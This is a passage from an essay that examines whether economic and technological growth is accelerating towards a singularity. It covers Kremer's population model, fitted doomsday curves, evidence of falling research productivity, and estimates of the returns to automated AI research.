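Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that the growth rate rises with population and gave only a loose reason for it. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived the relationship from two older ideas in economics. One is that an invention costs the same to develop however many people use it, so technology improves faster for everyone when a larger population provides more potential inventors. The other is Thomas Malthus's view that, before modern times, population grew to the limit that technology could support.

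The derivation takes four steps.

1. Output depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land. With land set to 1, output is A·p^α, where α is a number below 1, so income per person is y = A·p^(α−1). More people on the same land means less for each.
2. Population grows when income is above some level ȳ and shrinks when it is below. It therefore settles where income equals ȳ, which gives p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)). Kremer puts land's share of output, 1 − α, at about a third. Doubling the level of technology then multiplies population by eight and leaves each person as poor as before.
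3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Technology's growth rate is therefore g·p, where g is research productivity per person.
4. By step 2, population's growth rate is 1/(1−α) times technology's. By step 3, it is therefore c·p, where c = g/(1−α).

The last step gives dp/dt = c·p², which is von Foerster's equation. Starting from p₀ people, the solution is p = p₀/(1 − c·p₀·t), which reaches infinity after 1/(c·p₀) years. This result requires both ideas. If technology improved at a steady rate regardless of the number of people, population would grow exponentially and would not reach infinity in a finite time.

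Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. Each additional billion people was associated with an extra 0.52 percentage points of annual population growth. The fitted growth rate at a population of zero was zero, as the model requires, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. When he gave more weight to long periods, whose averages are steadier, population accounted for 62%. Three other sets of population estimates gave similar results.

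His coefficient also implies a date at which population would become infinite, given a starting point. Starting from 900 million people in 1800, that date is 2012. Starting from 170 million in the year 1, it is 1123, which is so far off that the relationship cannot have held at the same strength throughout the past two thousand years.

### The test on isolated regions

Population and technology have both risen over time, so a correlation between them in world totals is weak evidence that one causes the other. Kremer therefore looked at regions that had no contact with each other. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, the rising sea separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If population density was about the same everywhere, the larger regions started with more people, and Kremer's model predicts that their technology would have advanced faster.

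By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Australia's people were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and the means to make fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. This ranking of the five regions matches their order by land area. If technology were unrelated to land area, the chance of such a match would be 1 in 120.

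Kremer also calculated the population density his model predicted for each region. He set the strength of the feedback to match the Old World's actual density, then used the same value for the other regions.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
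| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The figures for Australia and Tasmania are close, but the one for the Americas is too low by a factor of six. To match the Old World, the feedback also had to be about six times as strong as Kremer had estimated from world population. He acknowledges both gaps and suggests that bad estimates for 10,000 BC or differences in land quality could explain them.

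This is still the best evidence that population itself matters, because technology that advanced independently of population would not produce a ranking by size. But there are only five cases, and the regions differed in more than size. The geographer Jared Diamond has argued that Eurasia also had most of the large animals and many of the grasses that people could domesticate, which could explain why it was ahead of the Americas and Australia. This difference cannot explain the losses in Tasmania, which was once joined to Australia.

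### Curves for economic output

The physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) extended the method to the economy in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. They examined world population and output since the year 0, along with stock market indices from as early as 1790, and found that all had grown faster than exponentially. They fitted curves of the form (T − t)^z, with z negative, which reach infinity at date T, and estimated T at 2052, give or take ten years.

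They interpret a singularity in a fitted curve as a sign that the system is about to change its behaviour, as water does when it freezes, and not as a forecast of infinite population. They note that population growth peaked in 1970 and argue that the change had already begun. Their reasons are that the 80 years between the peak and the projected singularity are only about 4% of the period they studied, and that transitions in real systems are more gradual than in the mathematics.

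That makes their claim hard to test. A slowdown eighty years before the critical date counts as support for it, and continued acceleration presumably would too. The date is also less firm than the margin of ten years implies. They got it by adding a wave to the curve, whose swings come faster as the date approaches. Without the wave, the best-fitting date for population is 2078, and they found that curves ending in 2030, 2040 or 2050 could all capture the acceleration. The curve that ends in 2078 gives about 12 billion people for 2026, nearly 50% more than there are.

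In 2020 David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, modelled the growth of gross world product, the total output of all economies. In his model, the average growth rate depends on the economy's size, and random shocks push growth above or below that average. He fitted the model to figures from 10,000 BC to 2019 to estimate whether size speeds growth up or slows it down. He found that it speeds growth up, and in half of the simulated futures output reached infinity by 2047.

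Roodman did not take the date literally either. He thought the infinity showed that the model left something out, such as the natural resources an economy uses up, and that the long record suggests instability, which could end in collapse as well as takeoff. His model also treats each shock as independent of the last, yet actual growth was repeatedly faster than the model predicted in the nineteenth century and repeatedly slower in recent decades. If spells of fast and slow growth last for generations, the range of possible dates is wider than his simulations show.

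### How much of the record is guesswork

The three studies depend heavily on the same few sources, so they are not fully independent confirmations of one another. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The atlas draws on records such as Roman and Chinese censuses for dates after 200 BC, and on archaeology for earlier dates. The economic historian Angus Maddison relied on the same atlas for all his estimates before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a set of research notes for a book on the long-term future. The notes identify only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the very long run, by Maddison and Brad DeLong.

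DeLong (1998) used Kremer's population figures and Maddison's estimates of income per person, which began in 1820. For much of the earlier period, he estimated income per person from population growth, using a formula based on the years from about 1850 to 1950, when countries' populations grew faster as income per person rose. Johansen and Sornette used DeLong's output series and found that output and population had the same critical date. Since DeLong had calculated much of the output series from population, this agreement adds little evidence for that date.

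Population estimates differ widely. For the year 1, Kremer's source has 170 million people, the United Nations series used by Johansen and Sornette has about 300 million, and the doomsday formula gives 95 million. The choice of estimate affects whether growth appears to have accelerated before 1600. With Kremer's figure, annual growth averaged 0.037% between 10,000 BC and the year 1 and 0.073% from then until 1600, a clear acceleration. If there were 300 million people in the year 1 and 600 million in 1600, growth averaged 0.043% in both periods, with no acceleration for over eleven thousand years.

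Kremer argues that random errors in the estimates would weaken the relationship he found, because underestimating the population at one date makes the growth that follows look too fast, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth. He adds that the compilers' preconceptions would not have helped him, since McEvedy and Jones describe population as rising after a great invention and then levelling off. Both points are fair, and bad data probably did not create his result, but the data may still not be good enough to reveal the shape of the curve before 1700.

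### A smooth curve or a few jumps

In a 2020 essay, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that growth is far faster now than in the Stone Age but denied that the record shows a smooth hyperbola. He argued that the figures from before modern times are too poor, and that a few jumps, chiefly the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution, may explain the same facts.

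Kremer's own population table provides a check on his coefficient of 0.52 points per billion. The last column below gives the average growth rate that the coefficient implies over each period.

| Period | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth from Kremer's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 0.006% |
| 1000–200 BC | 50 to 150 | 0.14% | 0.04% |
| 200 BC–AD 1000 | 150 to 265 | 0.05% | 0.10% |
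| 1000–1700 | 265 to 610 | 0.12% | 0.21% |
| 1700–1800 | 610 to 900 | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1950 | 900 to 2,516 | 0.69% | 0.76% |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 to 5,333 | 1.9% | 1.9% |

The match after 1700 is excellent, and Drozd-Rzoska (2025) also finds that a doomsday curve describes the first 290 years of the Anthropocene, the era of large-scale human impact on the planet, very well. Before 1700 the coefficient is wrong by a factor of two to five, too low in antiquity and too high afterwards. Population also grew more slowly between 1000 and 1700 than between 1000 and 200 BC, although there were at least four times as many people. Kremer attributes such lapses to disasters, including the Mongol conquests, the Black Death, the Thirty Years' War and the fall of China's Ming dynasty. That may be right, but the lapses cover most of recorded history before 1700.

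An observer in 200 BC who fitted a hyperbola to population growth since 1000 BC would have expected an infinite population in AD 200. Instead, the population grew more slowly for the next twelve centuries.

Hanson (2000) turned the idea of jumps into a model. He fitted DeLong's series for world output with a sequence of exponential growth modes, each with its own doubling time. The economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. The last figure implies growth of about 11% a year, which the world economy has never reached. In Hanson's model, this is because the present is still a mixture of farming and industry.

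The curve in this model never becomes vertical, but it can change more abruptly than the hyperbola. The economy doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. A similar jump from the industrial mode would give an economy that doubles every nine to sixteen days. Hanson thought the pattern weakly suggested such a mode within the next century. The evidence is weak because there have been only two transitions, and the record doesn't show what would cause a third. The model also put industrial growth at about 11% a year, but world growth has not moved towards that rate since 2000 and is still around 3%.

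Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, takes the idea of a single break furthest. He treats income before modern times as stagnant and uses a statistical test to estimate that world output began to follow a power law in 1700. The date is plausible, but the test assumes that a threshold exists and only estimates where it lies, so it cannot show that a break fits better than a smooth curve.

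Both readings agree on premise (1) over the very long run, since growth today is hundreds of times faster than it was among hunter-gatherers. They differ on premise (2). If growth is hyperbolic, growth itself causes faster growth, so it should keep accelerating unless something interferes. If growth came in jumps, the record gives no reason to expect another acceleration until someone identifies the next jump. The evidence before 1700 favours jumps, and the evidence since then fits a hyperbola until about 1990.

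### Falling fertility and the broken loop

Growth has not accelerated since about 1960 on any of these measures. Population growth has fallen to less than half its peak rate, and world output grows more slowly than it did in the 1960s. Hart notes that population doubled from two billion to four billion in the 48 years to 1974, then doubled again to eight billion in the 48 years to 2022. Because the doubling time did not shorten, this growth was no faster than exponential, and it has slowed further since.

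The sixty years from 1960 to 2020 are a long interruption, even in a record of twelve thousand years, because they fall close to the doomsday formula's asymptote. The formula implies that population should have grown almost tenfold in that time, as much as in the six centuries before 1960, but it grew by a factor of 2.6.

Kremer's full model explains why population growth slows. Step 2 of the derivation assumes that population adjusts to new technology at once, but people can have only so many children. As technology improves faster and faster, population eventually fails to keep up, and income per person starts to rise. Poor families have more surviving children as their incomes rise, but above a certain income birth rates fall, because parents' time is worth more and they spend more on educating each child. Demographers call the change from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic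 transition. In the model, this transition stops population growth from accelerating, with no need for famine or a limit on resources, although Kremer already knew that growth was slowing when he wrote in 1993.

The United Nations projects that population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slowly, but that peak may be too high. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) finds that the fall in fertility has been concentrated in low- and middle-income countries. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) reports an analysis in which global fertility in 2026 has probably fallen below the replacement rate for the first time. Population can keep rising for decades after that because so many people are young.

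This supports the reply to the objection about 1960 in Slate Star Codex's essay on world economic growth. Hyperbolic growth depended on a loop in which people produced ideas and ideas led to more people. Falling fertility broke that loop because more technology no longer leads to more people, so there is no reason to expect acceleration. The old pattern could return if technology began to produce researchers in another way, for instance as AI systems that money can buy.

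A more general version of the research equation, which Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones, shows how much depends on the feedback loop between population and technology. The annual improvement in technology is proportional to p^ψ·A^φ, where p is population, A is the level of technology, ψ measures how much additional people help and φ how much existing technology helps. Kremer estimates that ψ is about 1.2 and φ about 0.4. Technology reaches infinity in a finite time only if its annual improvement rises faster than in proportion to A.

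- When population follows technology, as it did under Malthus's conditions, p is proportional to A³. The improvement is then proportional to A⁴, and technology reaches infinity at a definite date.
- When population is constant, the improvement is proportional to A^0.4. Technology keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.
- When the number of researchers rises in proportion to output, and output rises in proportion to technology, the improvement is proportional to A^1.6, and there is an asymptote again.

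The reply therefore has a sound basis in theory, and it means that the slowdown since 1960 does not refute Kremer's mechanism. But it also weakens the original argument. A defender who accepts it can no longer say that the historical curve is heading towards the vertical by itself, since the curve bent away two generations ago. The dates of 2047 and 2052 come from fitting a loop that has stopped working, so they do not indicate when a new one might start.

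Falling fertility cannot be the whole explanation either. New ideas depend on the number of researchers, which grew much faster than population after 1960 because countries moved a rising share of their workers into laboratories and universities. On Kremer's account, technology should have kept speeding up for as long as that share was rising.

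## Evidence that innovation is slowing

By most measures, the growing number of researchers since 1960 has not made technology advance faster. In the 1960s, several scientists expected progress to run into limits, and economists have since tried to measure the slowdown.

### Price, Platt and Stent on saturation

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted journals, papers and scientists for his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) and found that their numbers had doubled about every fifteen years for close to three centuries. As a result, 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive when he wrote. The total doubles three times in a 45-year career, so by the end of that career, seven-eighths of all scientists to date have started work during it. Price pointed out that the proportion had been just as high in 1700, so it did not make the 1960s special.

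Price calculated that another hundredfold increase in science would give two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. With science doubling every fifteen years, that increase would take a century, while the population was doubling only about every fifty years. He concluded that the growth of science had to be logistic and had probably passed its midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s. He also thought that the number of good scientists rises only with the square root of the total, so doubling the good ones takes four times as many scientists.

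The number of papers published each year has not levelled off as he expected. It has kept growing by about 4% a year, doubling roughly every 17 years. His arithmetic still holds, however, because no activity can increase its share of the workforce for ever.

The biophysicist John Platt argued in "The Step to Man", a 1965 article in *Science*, that many of the S-curves of modern life were near their steepest point at the same time. He concluded that the mid-twentieth century was a step between two plateaus, and that people living through it would see faster change than anyone before or after them. Communication speed, for example, had already reached its limit, because radio signals travelled at the speed of light.

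The speed record that Stine extrapolated has hardly risen since 1969, which supports Platt, but the growth in computing does not. In 1965, the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals, a pattern now known as Moore's law. A chip then held about fifty components, and the largest now hold around a hundred billion transistors.

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent gave two reasons to expect an end to progress in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969). The first was that a science can exhaust its important questions, as he thought his own field nearly had. He borrowed Henry Adams's picture of accelerating knowledge but drew the opposite conclusion, that if science has a limit, acceleration brings it closer. A field that has answered half of its questions and doubles its knowledge every fifteen years has only fifteen years left, even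 though it is moving faster than ever. His second reason was that progress needs people with a drive to master the world, and he thought prosperity was removing that drive. He took the beatniks and hippies as early signs.

Stent was wrong that little remained to be discovered in molecular biology. Four years after his book, researchers moved genes from one organism into another, and genome sequencing and gene editing followed. His point about speed is still a good one, because rapid progress in a field is not evidence that much of it remains to be discovered.

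### Gordon on American growth

The economist Robert Gordon found something like Platt's step in US statistics. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 transformed daily life in a way that can happen only once. In 1870 most families carried their own water and lit their homes with flames. By 1940 most city homes had running water, electricity and a flush toilet. In 1958 jet airliners began to cross the Atlantic at about the speed they fly today. Gordon thinks progress after 1970 was rapid in entertainment, communication and computing but slow in food, clothing, housing and transport.

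Output per hour of work grew by 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, by 2.8% from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Some of that growth came from better-educated workers and more machinery. The change is sharper in total factor productivity, the part of output that neither labour nor capital explains.

| Period | US total factor productivity, growth per year (Gordon) |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.9% |
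| 1970–1994 | 0.6% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.0% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.4% |

Productivity growth has picked up since. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that total factor productivity rose about 1.3% in 2024, on a slightly different measure. Output per hour grew by roughly 2% in 2025, though part of that reflects investment in equipment such as data centres. A few good years do not show that the slowdown has ended, because the revival of 1994–2004 lasted a decade and then faded. A rate of 1.3% is also only about two-thirds of the US average over the fifty years after 1920.

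Gordon's figures count against an acceleration in the United States over the past century, but they cover only that country. In some other countries, people's lives changed faster after 1950 than American lives ever had. According to *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (Buera, Kornejew and colleagues, 2026), income per person rose about elevenfold in Japan and sixfold in China between 1950 and 2000. Both countries produced few major innovations and grew by adopting what others had invented. Such growth has to slow as a country catches up, so it cannot sustain the acceleration indefinitely.

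### Research effort and its yield

Growth could slow because societies put less effort into research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by expressing growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth that each researcher produces. They measured the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly educated workers, which gives the number of people the money could hire.

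The strongest example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020) is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort at more than thirty chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. If each researcher had stayed as productive as in 1971, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold. It stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Each doubling of chip density took about 14% more researchers than the one before.

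Bloom and colleagues tried counting research spending in different ways, and the most conservative still gives an eightfold fall in research productivity. Doubling the number of researchers may also produce less than twice as many ideas, since some duplicate each other's work. When they adjusted for this by raising research effort to the power of three-quarters, the 18-fold fall became about ninefold. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies they examined.

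Research productivity has fallen across the US economy as a whole. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth fell by a little under half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Kurzweil responds to evidence of decline within fields by arguing that new technologies replace old ones. Research productivity could fall in every field and stay constant overall if people kept opening new fields, as they did when they went from steam to electricity to semiconductors. New fields did appear throughout this period, but they didn't make up for diminishing returns in the old ones.

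The result depends on how one counts ideas. Bloom and colleagues count a fixed percentage improvement as one unit, and they concede that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The result reverses if one counts added transistors instead. Chip density rose about three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher added around 160,000 times as many transistors per chip in 2014 as in 1971. The percentage measure is still the right one for judging the Spike, because faster-than-exponential growth requires a rising percentage rate.

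### Huebner's count of innovations

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) tried to measure innovation by taking 7,198 events since 1453 from a reference book on the history of science and technology and dividing the number in each year by world population. The rate rose until the nineteenth century and then fell. His fitted curve peaks in 1873, at about 16 innovations a year per billion people, and in 2024 drops below three, the highest rate reached during the Dark Ages. By adding up the curve, he estimated that humanity had already reached 85% of the economic limit of technology and would reach 95% in 2038.

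Huebner told Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that his forecast for 2024 did not mean a return of the Dark Ages, because a much larger population would still produce far more innovations in total. By his formula, the annual total rises from about 23 in 1873 to about 41 around 1980, then falls back to about 23 in 2024. The predicted fall is the risky part of the forecast, and it cannot be tested with the book he used, which ends in 2003.

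Huebner's second piece of evidence was the number of US patents per head, which peaked in 1916. John Smart, who ran a foundation for the study of accelerating change, objected that Huebner had left out the most recent figures. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports Smart's calculation that the rate was back to 95% of its peak. The rate has since passed that peak. US residents received about 167,000 patents in 2019, or about 500 per million people, while Huebner's highest ten-year average was below 400. Changes in patent law and company strategy explain some of the rise, but the patent record no longer follows the bell curve Huebner saw in it.

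Smart also objected that much of modern progress happens "under the hood". A new car may look like an old one, but designing and building it takes an immense amount of computation that nobody lists as an invention. Huebner replied that if historians of technology do not notice a change, it is probably minor. Neither argument settles the question. Historians can take decades to recognise which changes mattered, which would make recent counts too low, but the bias towards recent events found in milestone lists would make them too high.

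Smart partly agreed with Huebner, suggesting in his review that human innovation may level off as incomes rise and people's needs are met. *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (stbalbach, 2005), a web forum post, quotes the passage. Smart's view is close to Stent's argument, except that Smart expected machines to carry on innovating.

Buera and colleagues used language models to extract 54,079 innovations up to 1999 from Wikipedia, a much larger count than Huebner's, and their results differ from his. In their data, innovations per head in the United States rise steadily for two centuries, including the whole period in which Huebner found a decline. Britain's rate has stagnated since the Industrial Revolution, and the German and French rates fell after the Second World War. Their comparison with patents suggests that Wikipedia does not over-represent English-speaking countries,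 but the comparison covers only recent decades, so it cannot show whether Wikipedia under-counts old inventions. Huebner's worldwide peak in 1873 may therefore come from his choice of book and from dividing by world population, which grew fastest in countries with little research.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

Another approach uses citations. In 2023, Park, Leahey and Funk, in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, measured whether a new work replaces earlier work or builds on it. Their CD index looks at papers published in the following five years:

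CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The index is (F − B) / (F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If F is 8, B is 2 and R is 5, the index is 0.4. The scale runs from 1, for a paper that makes its predecessors irrelevant, to −1, for one that reinforces them. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62.

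Across 25 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell by 92% to 100% from 1945 to 2010, depending on the field. In the physical sciences, it fell from 0.36 to zero. The average for patents fell similarly from 1980. But the number of highly disruptive works published each year stayed nearly constant, so their share shrank only because the number of other works grew.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced much of the decline to a fault in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero and the index is 1. A bug in the plotting software left nearly a million papers with this maximum score out of the charts, but they still counted in the averages. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did have references. These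 errors were more common in older records, so the average fell as record-keeping improved. When they removed the entries scoring 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics' main dataset was itself faulty because a fifth of it was material such as editorials, obituaries and children's books, which cite nothing. They also ran the critics' own statistical model, which controls for missing references, and still found a significant decline of 0.082 in the disruptiveness of papers between 1945 and 2010, which they compare to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

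Both sides can be largely right. The decline of 0.082 is statistically significant, but it is less than a quarter of the drop first reported for the physical sciences, so missing references probably account for most of that drop. According to Park and colleagues, nearly a hundred studies have found some decline, a few of them using text or economic data instead of citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) inventories this literature back to a 2017 analysis of 2.9 million US patents. However, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) finds that the number of highly disruptive patents has risen since 1980, particularly in information technology. The evidence for a collapse in originality is weak, and the evidence for acceleration is no stronger, because a fast-growing research system that produces a constant number of breakthroughs each year is making steady progress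 at a rising cost.

### Ideas, markets and missing output

Some economists accept that growth per researcher has fallen but deny that ideas are harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose, and firms that patented more still grew more productive at about the same rate as before. The growth that firms achieved apart from their patents fell. The magazine Asterisk adds that firms now produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. A breakthrough here is a patent whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk attributes the slower growth to better firms taking customers from worse ones less quickly than they used to.

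*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), which covers US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, finds that research raises a firm's productivity more than it once did. But research also makes rivals' technology obsolete sooner, so the gains do not last.

If these studies are right, better competition policy might restore some growth, which it could not do if the only problem were that easy discoveries are running out. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, though, because firms can choose to patent a larger share of what they invent. The Spike requires change in how people live, and inventions that mostly displace one another produce little of it, however many there are.

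Output statistics may also miss real gains. NBER's *Measuring and Accounting for Innovation in the Twenty-First Century* notes that the national accounts predate the digital economy and barely count free services. But the accounts also missed much of the value of electric light, clean water and antibiotics, so unmeasured gains can explain the slowdown only if they are larger now than before. The economist Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that the slowdown since 2004 had cost the United States nearly $3 trillion of output a year, and most estimates of the internet's unmeasured benefits fell well short of that.

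### What falling research productivity means for premise (2)

Premise (2) requires growth to keep accelerating, which means research effort must rise faster than research productivity falls. In the United States since the 1930s, effort has risen by 4.3% a year and productivity has fallen by 5.1% a year. Kurzweil was therefore right that success attracts more money and effort, but the extra effort has kept growth roughly exponential, not faster than exponential.

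Human research effort cannot grow by 4.3% a year indefinitely. The United States spends about 3.5% of its output on research. With a constant workforce, that growth would raise the share to 100% in about 78 years, by the same reasoning as Price's calculation. Countries such as China and India can keep adding researchers for some decades. But according to a paper from the Center for Global Development, the world is producing fewer potential innovators as birth rates fall, and researchers are getting older and taking longer to reach the frontier of their fields.

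None of this implies a ceiling on technology. Suppose the number of chip researchers had stopped growing when chip density was rising by 35% a year, and that research productivity kept falling by the same proportion with each doubling of density. Growth would have dropped to half that rate after about 15 years and to a quarter after 44, but over those 44 years chips would have improved more than a thousandfold. With enough additional researchers to sustain 35% growth, they would have improved about four-million-fold. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would keep slowing, but only physical limits or a loss of interest would stop it.

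The evidence also comes entirely from research that people did, with computers as tools. Huebner allowed that his curve might reflect the limits of the human brain rather than those of technology, and he named artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate of innovation again. The growth equation does not require researchers to be human. If machines could do research, research effort could grow as fast as people could build and run them, which might be far more than 5% a year.

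## Whether AI research can speed itself up

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, starting what he called an intelligence explosion. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

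The argument has a gap, because each machine can be better than the last without any becoming much better than the first. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine surpasses its designer, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink, or that arrive faster and faster. Economists already had an equation for research that shows when an explosion happens.

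### The research equation

The equation is the one that Kremer took from Charles Jones, with λ in place of ψ and 1 − β in place of φ:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is the quality of the software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and is below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

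Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ·L^λ/A^β. If L is fixed and β is positive, this rate falls as A rises. Chip makers avoided such a slowdown by employing 18 times as many researchers.

Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives a growth rate of c·A^(λ−β), where c = δk^λ. The returns ratio r = λ/β then determines whether growth speeds up, stays constant or slows down.

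- If r is below 1, each doubling of software quality lowers the growth rate. Progress continues but keeps slowing.
- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays the same, which is exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, each doubling raises the growth rate. Doubling times shrink by a constant factor, and the formula reaches infinity on a finite date.

The third case is the curve dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε) with ε = λ − β. It has the same form as Kremer's loop between people and ideas, but computers can run more copies of a program immediately, while a human population takes decades to grow.

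### What r measures

When growth is steady, r can be calculated from past growth. The growth rate of software quality, δ·L^λ/A^β, stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of research labour (L) equals β times the growth rate of quality (A), so r, which is λ/β, equals the growth rate of quality divided by that of labour. If software quality doubles four times while research labour doubles three times, r is 4/3.

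Values of r from different papers are often not comparable, because researchers measure both quantities in different ways. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) counts only labour and holds computing power fixed. Bloom and colleagues count research spending, which also pays for equipment and therefore gives a higher r.

The choice of what A measures matters even more. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, chip density grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.8%, which makes r about 5. Their figures for the whole US economy give an r of about a third. Despite the high r for chips, growth in chip density never became explosive, because doubling the density of chips does not double the number of chip designers. An r of 1 is the threshold for an explosion only if A is measured so that doubling it also doubles research labour.

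Nobody has such a measure for AI yet. Most estimates use training efficiency, the amount of computing needed to train a model to a given level. As Chan and colleagues explain, better training efficiency gives a company a more capable system, but it is unclear how many extra researchers that equals. Inference efficiency, the computing needed to run a model, is closer to a count of researchers, but no one has estimated r with it.

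Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research labour by counting the different people publishing papers in three subfields of AI. Their central values for r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

These estimates may be too high, because some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from the rapid growth in computing power over the same period. One sign of this is the average λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. Bloom and colleagues, who allowed for duplicated work, used a λ of three-quarters. But the estimates also mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

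### A blow-up in 17 months

Averaging the three subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and λ − β is 0.39. Chan and colleagues assume that software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, used these numbers to calculate when the formula reaches infinity.

1. A doubling time of 4.5 months is a growth rate of 0.693/4.5, or 0.154 a month.
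2. The time to infinity is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), which is 16.65 months.

| Month | Software quality, steady 4.5-month doubling | Software quality, with feedback | Pace of progress, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 26 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 10 | 380 | 10 |
| 16 | 12 | 4,100 | 26 |

Chan and colleagues also give 17 months, but as the time until progress is ten times as fast as now. They assume that the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the last. On these assumptions, the quantity that is doubling would reach infinity after 19 months. Li and colleagues' first doubling takes only 3.9 months, because they start with a growth rate equivalent to a 4.5-month doubling and the rate rises immediately.

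Chan and colleagues take the infinity to mark the point where the model breaks down, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Li and colleagues say their dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

The date is also very sensitive to the inputs. With β held at 1.01, the blow-up comes in 32 months if r is 1.2 and in 7 months if r is 1.9. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.75, with β lowered to match, it comes in 31 months.

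A larger problem is that the worked example starts at today's pace of progress, which leaves out the initial jump from adding AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could do the work of between two million and 200 million top researchers, if AI reaches expert level and costs about as much to run as it does today. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. With λ at 1.40, a thousandfold increase in labour would immediately multiply the pace of progress by about 16,000. The equation probably does not hold at that scale, and Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested it only against growth of a few percent a year.

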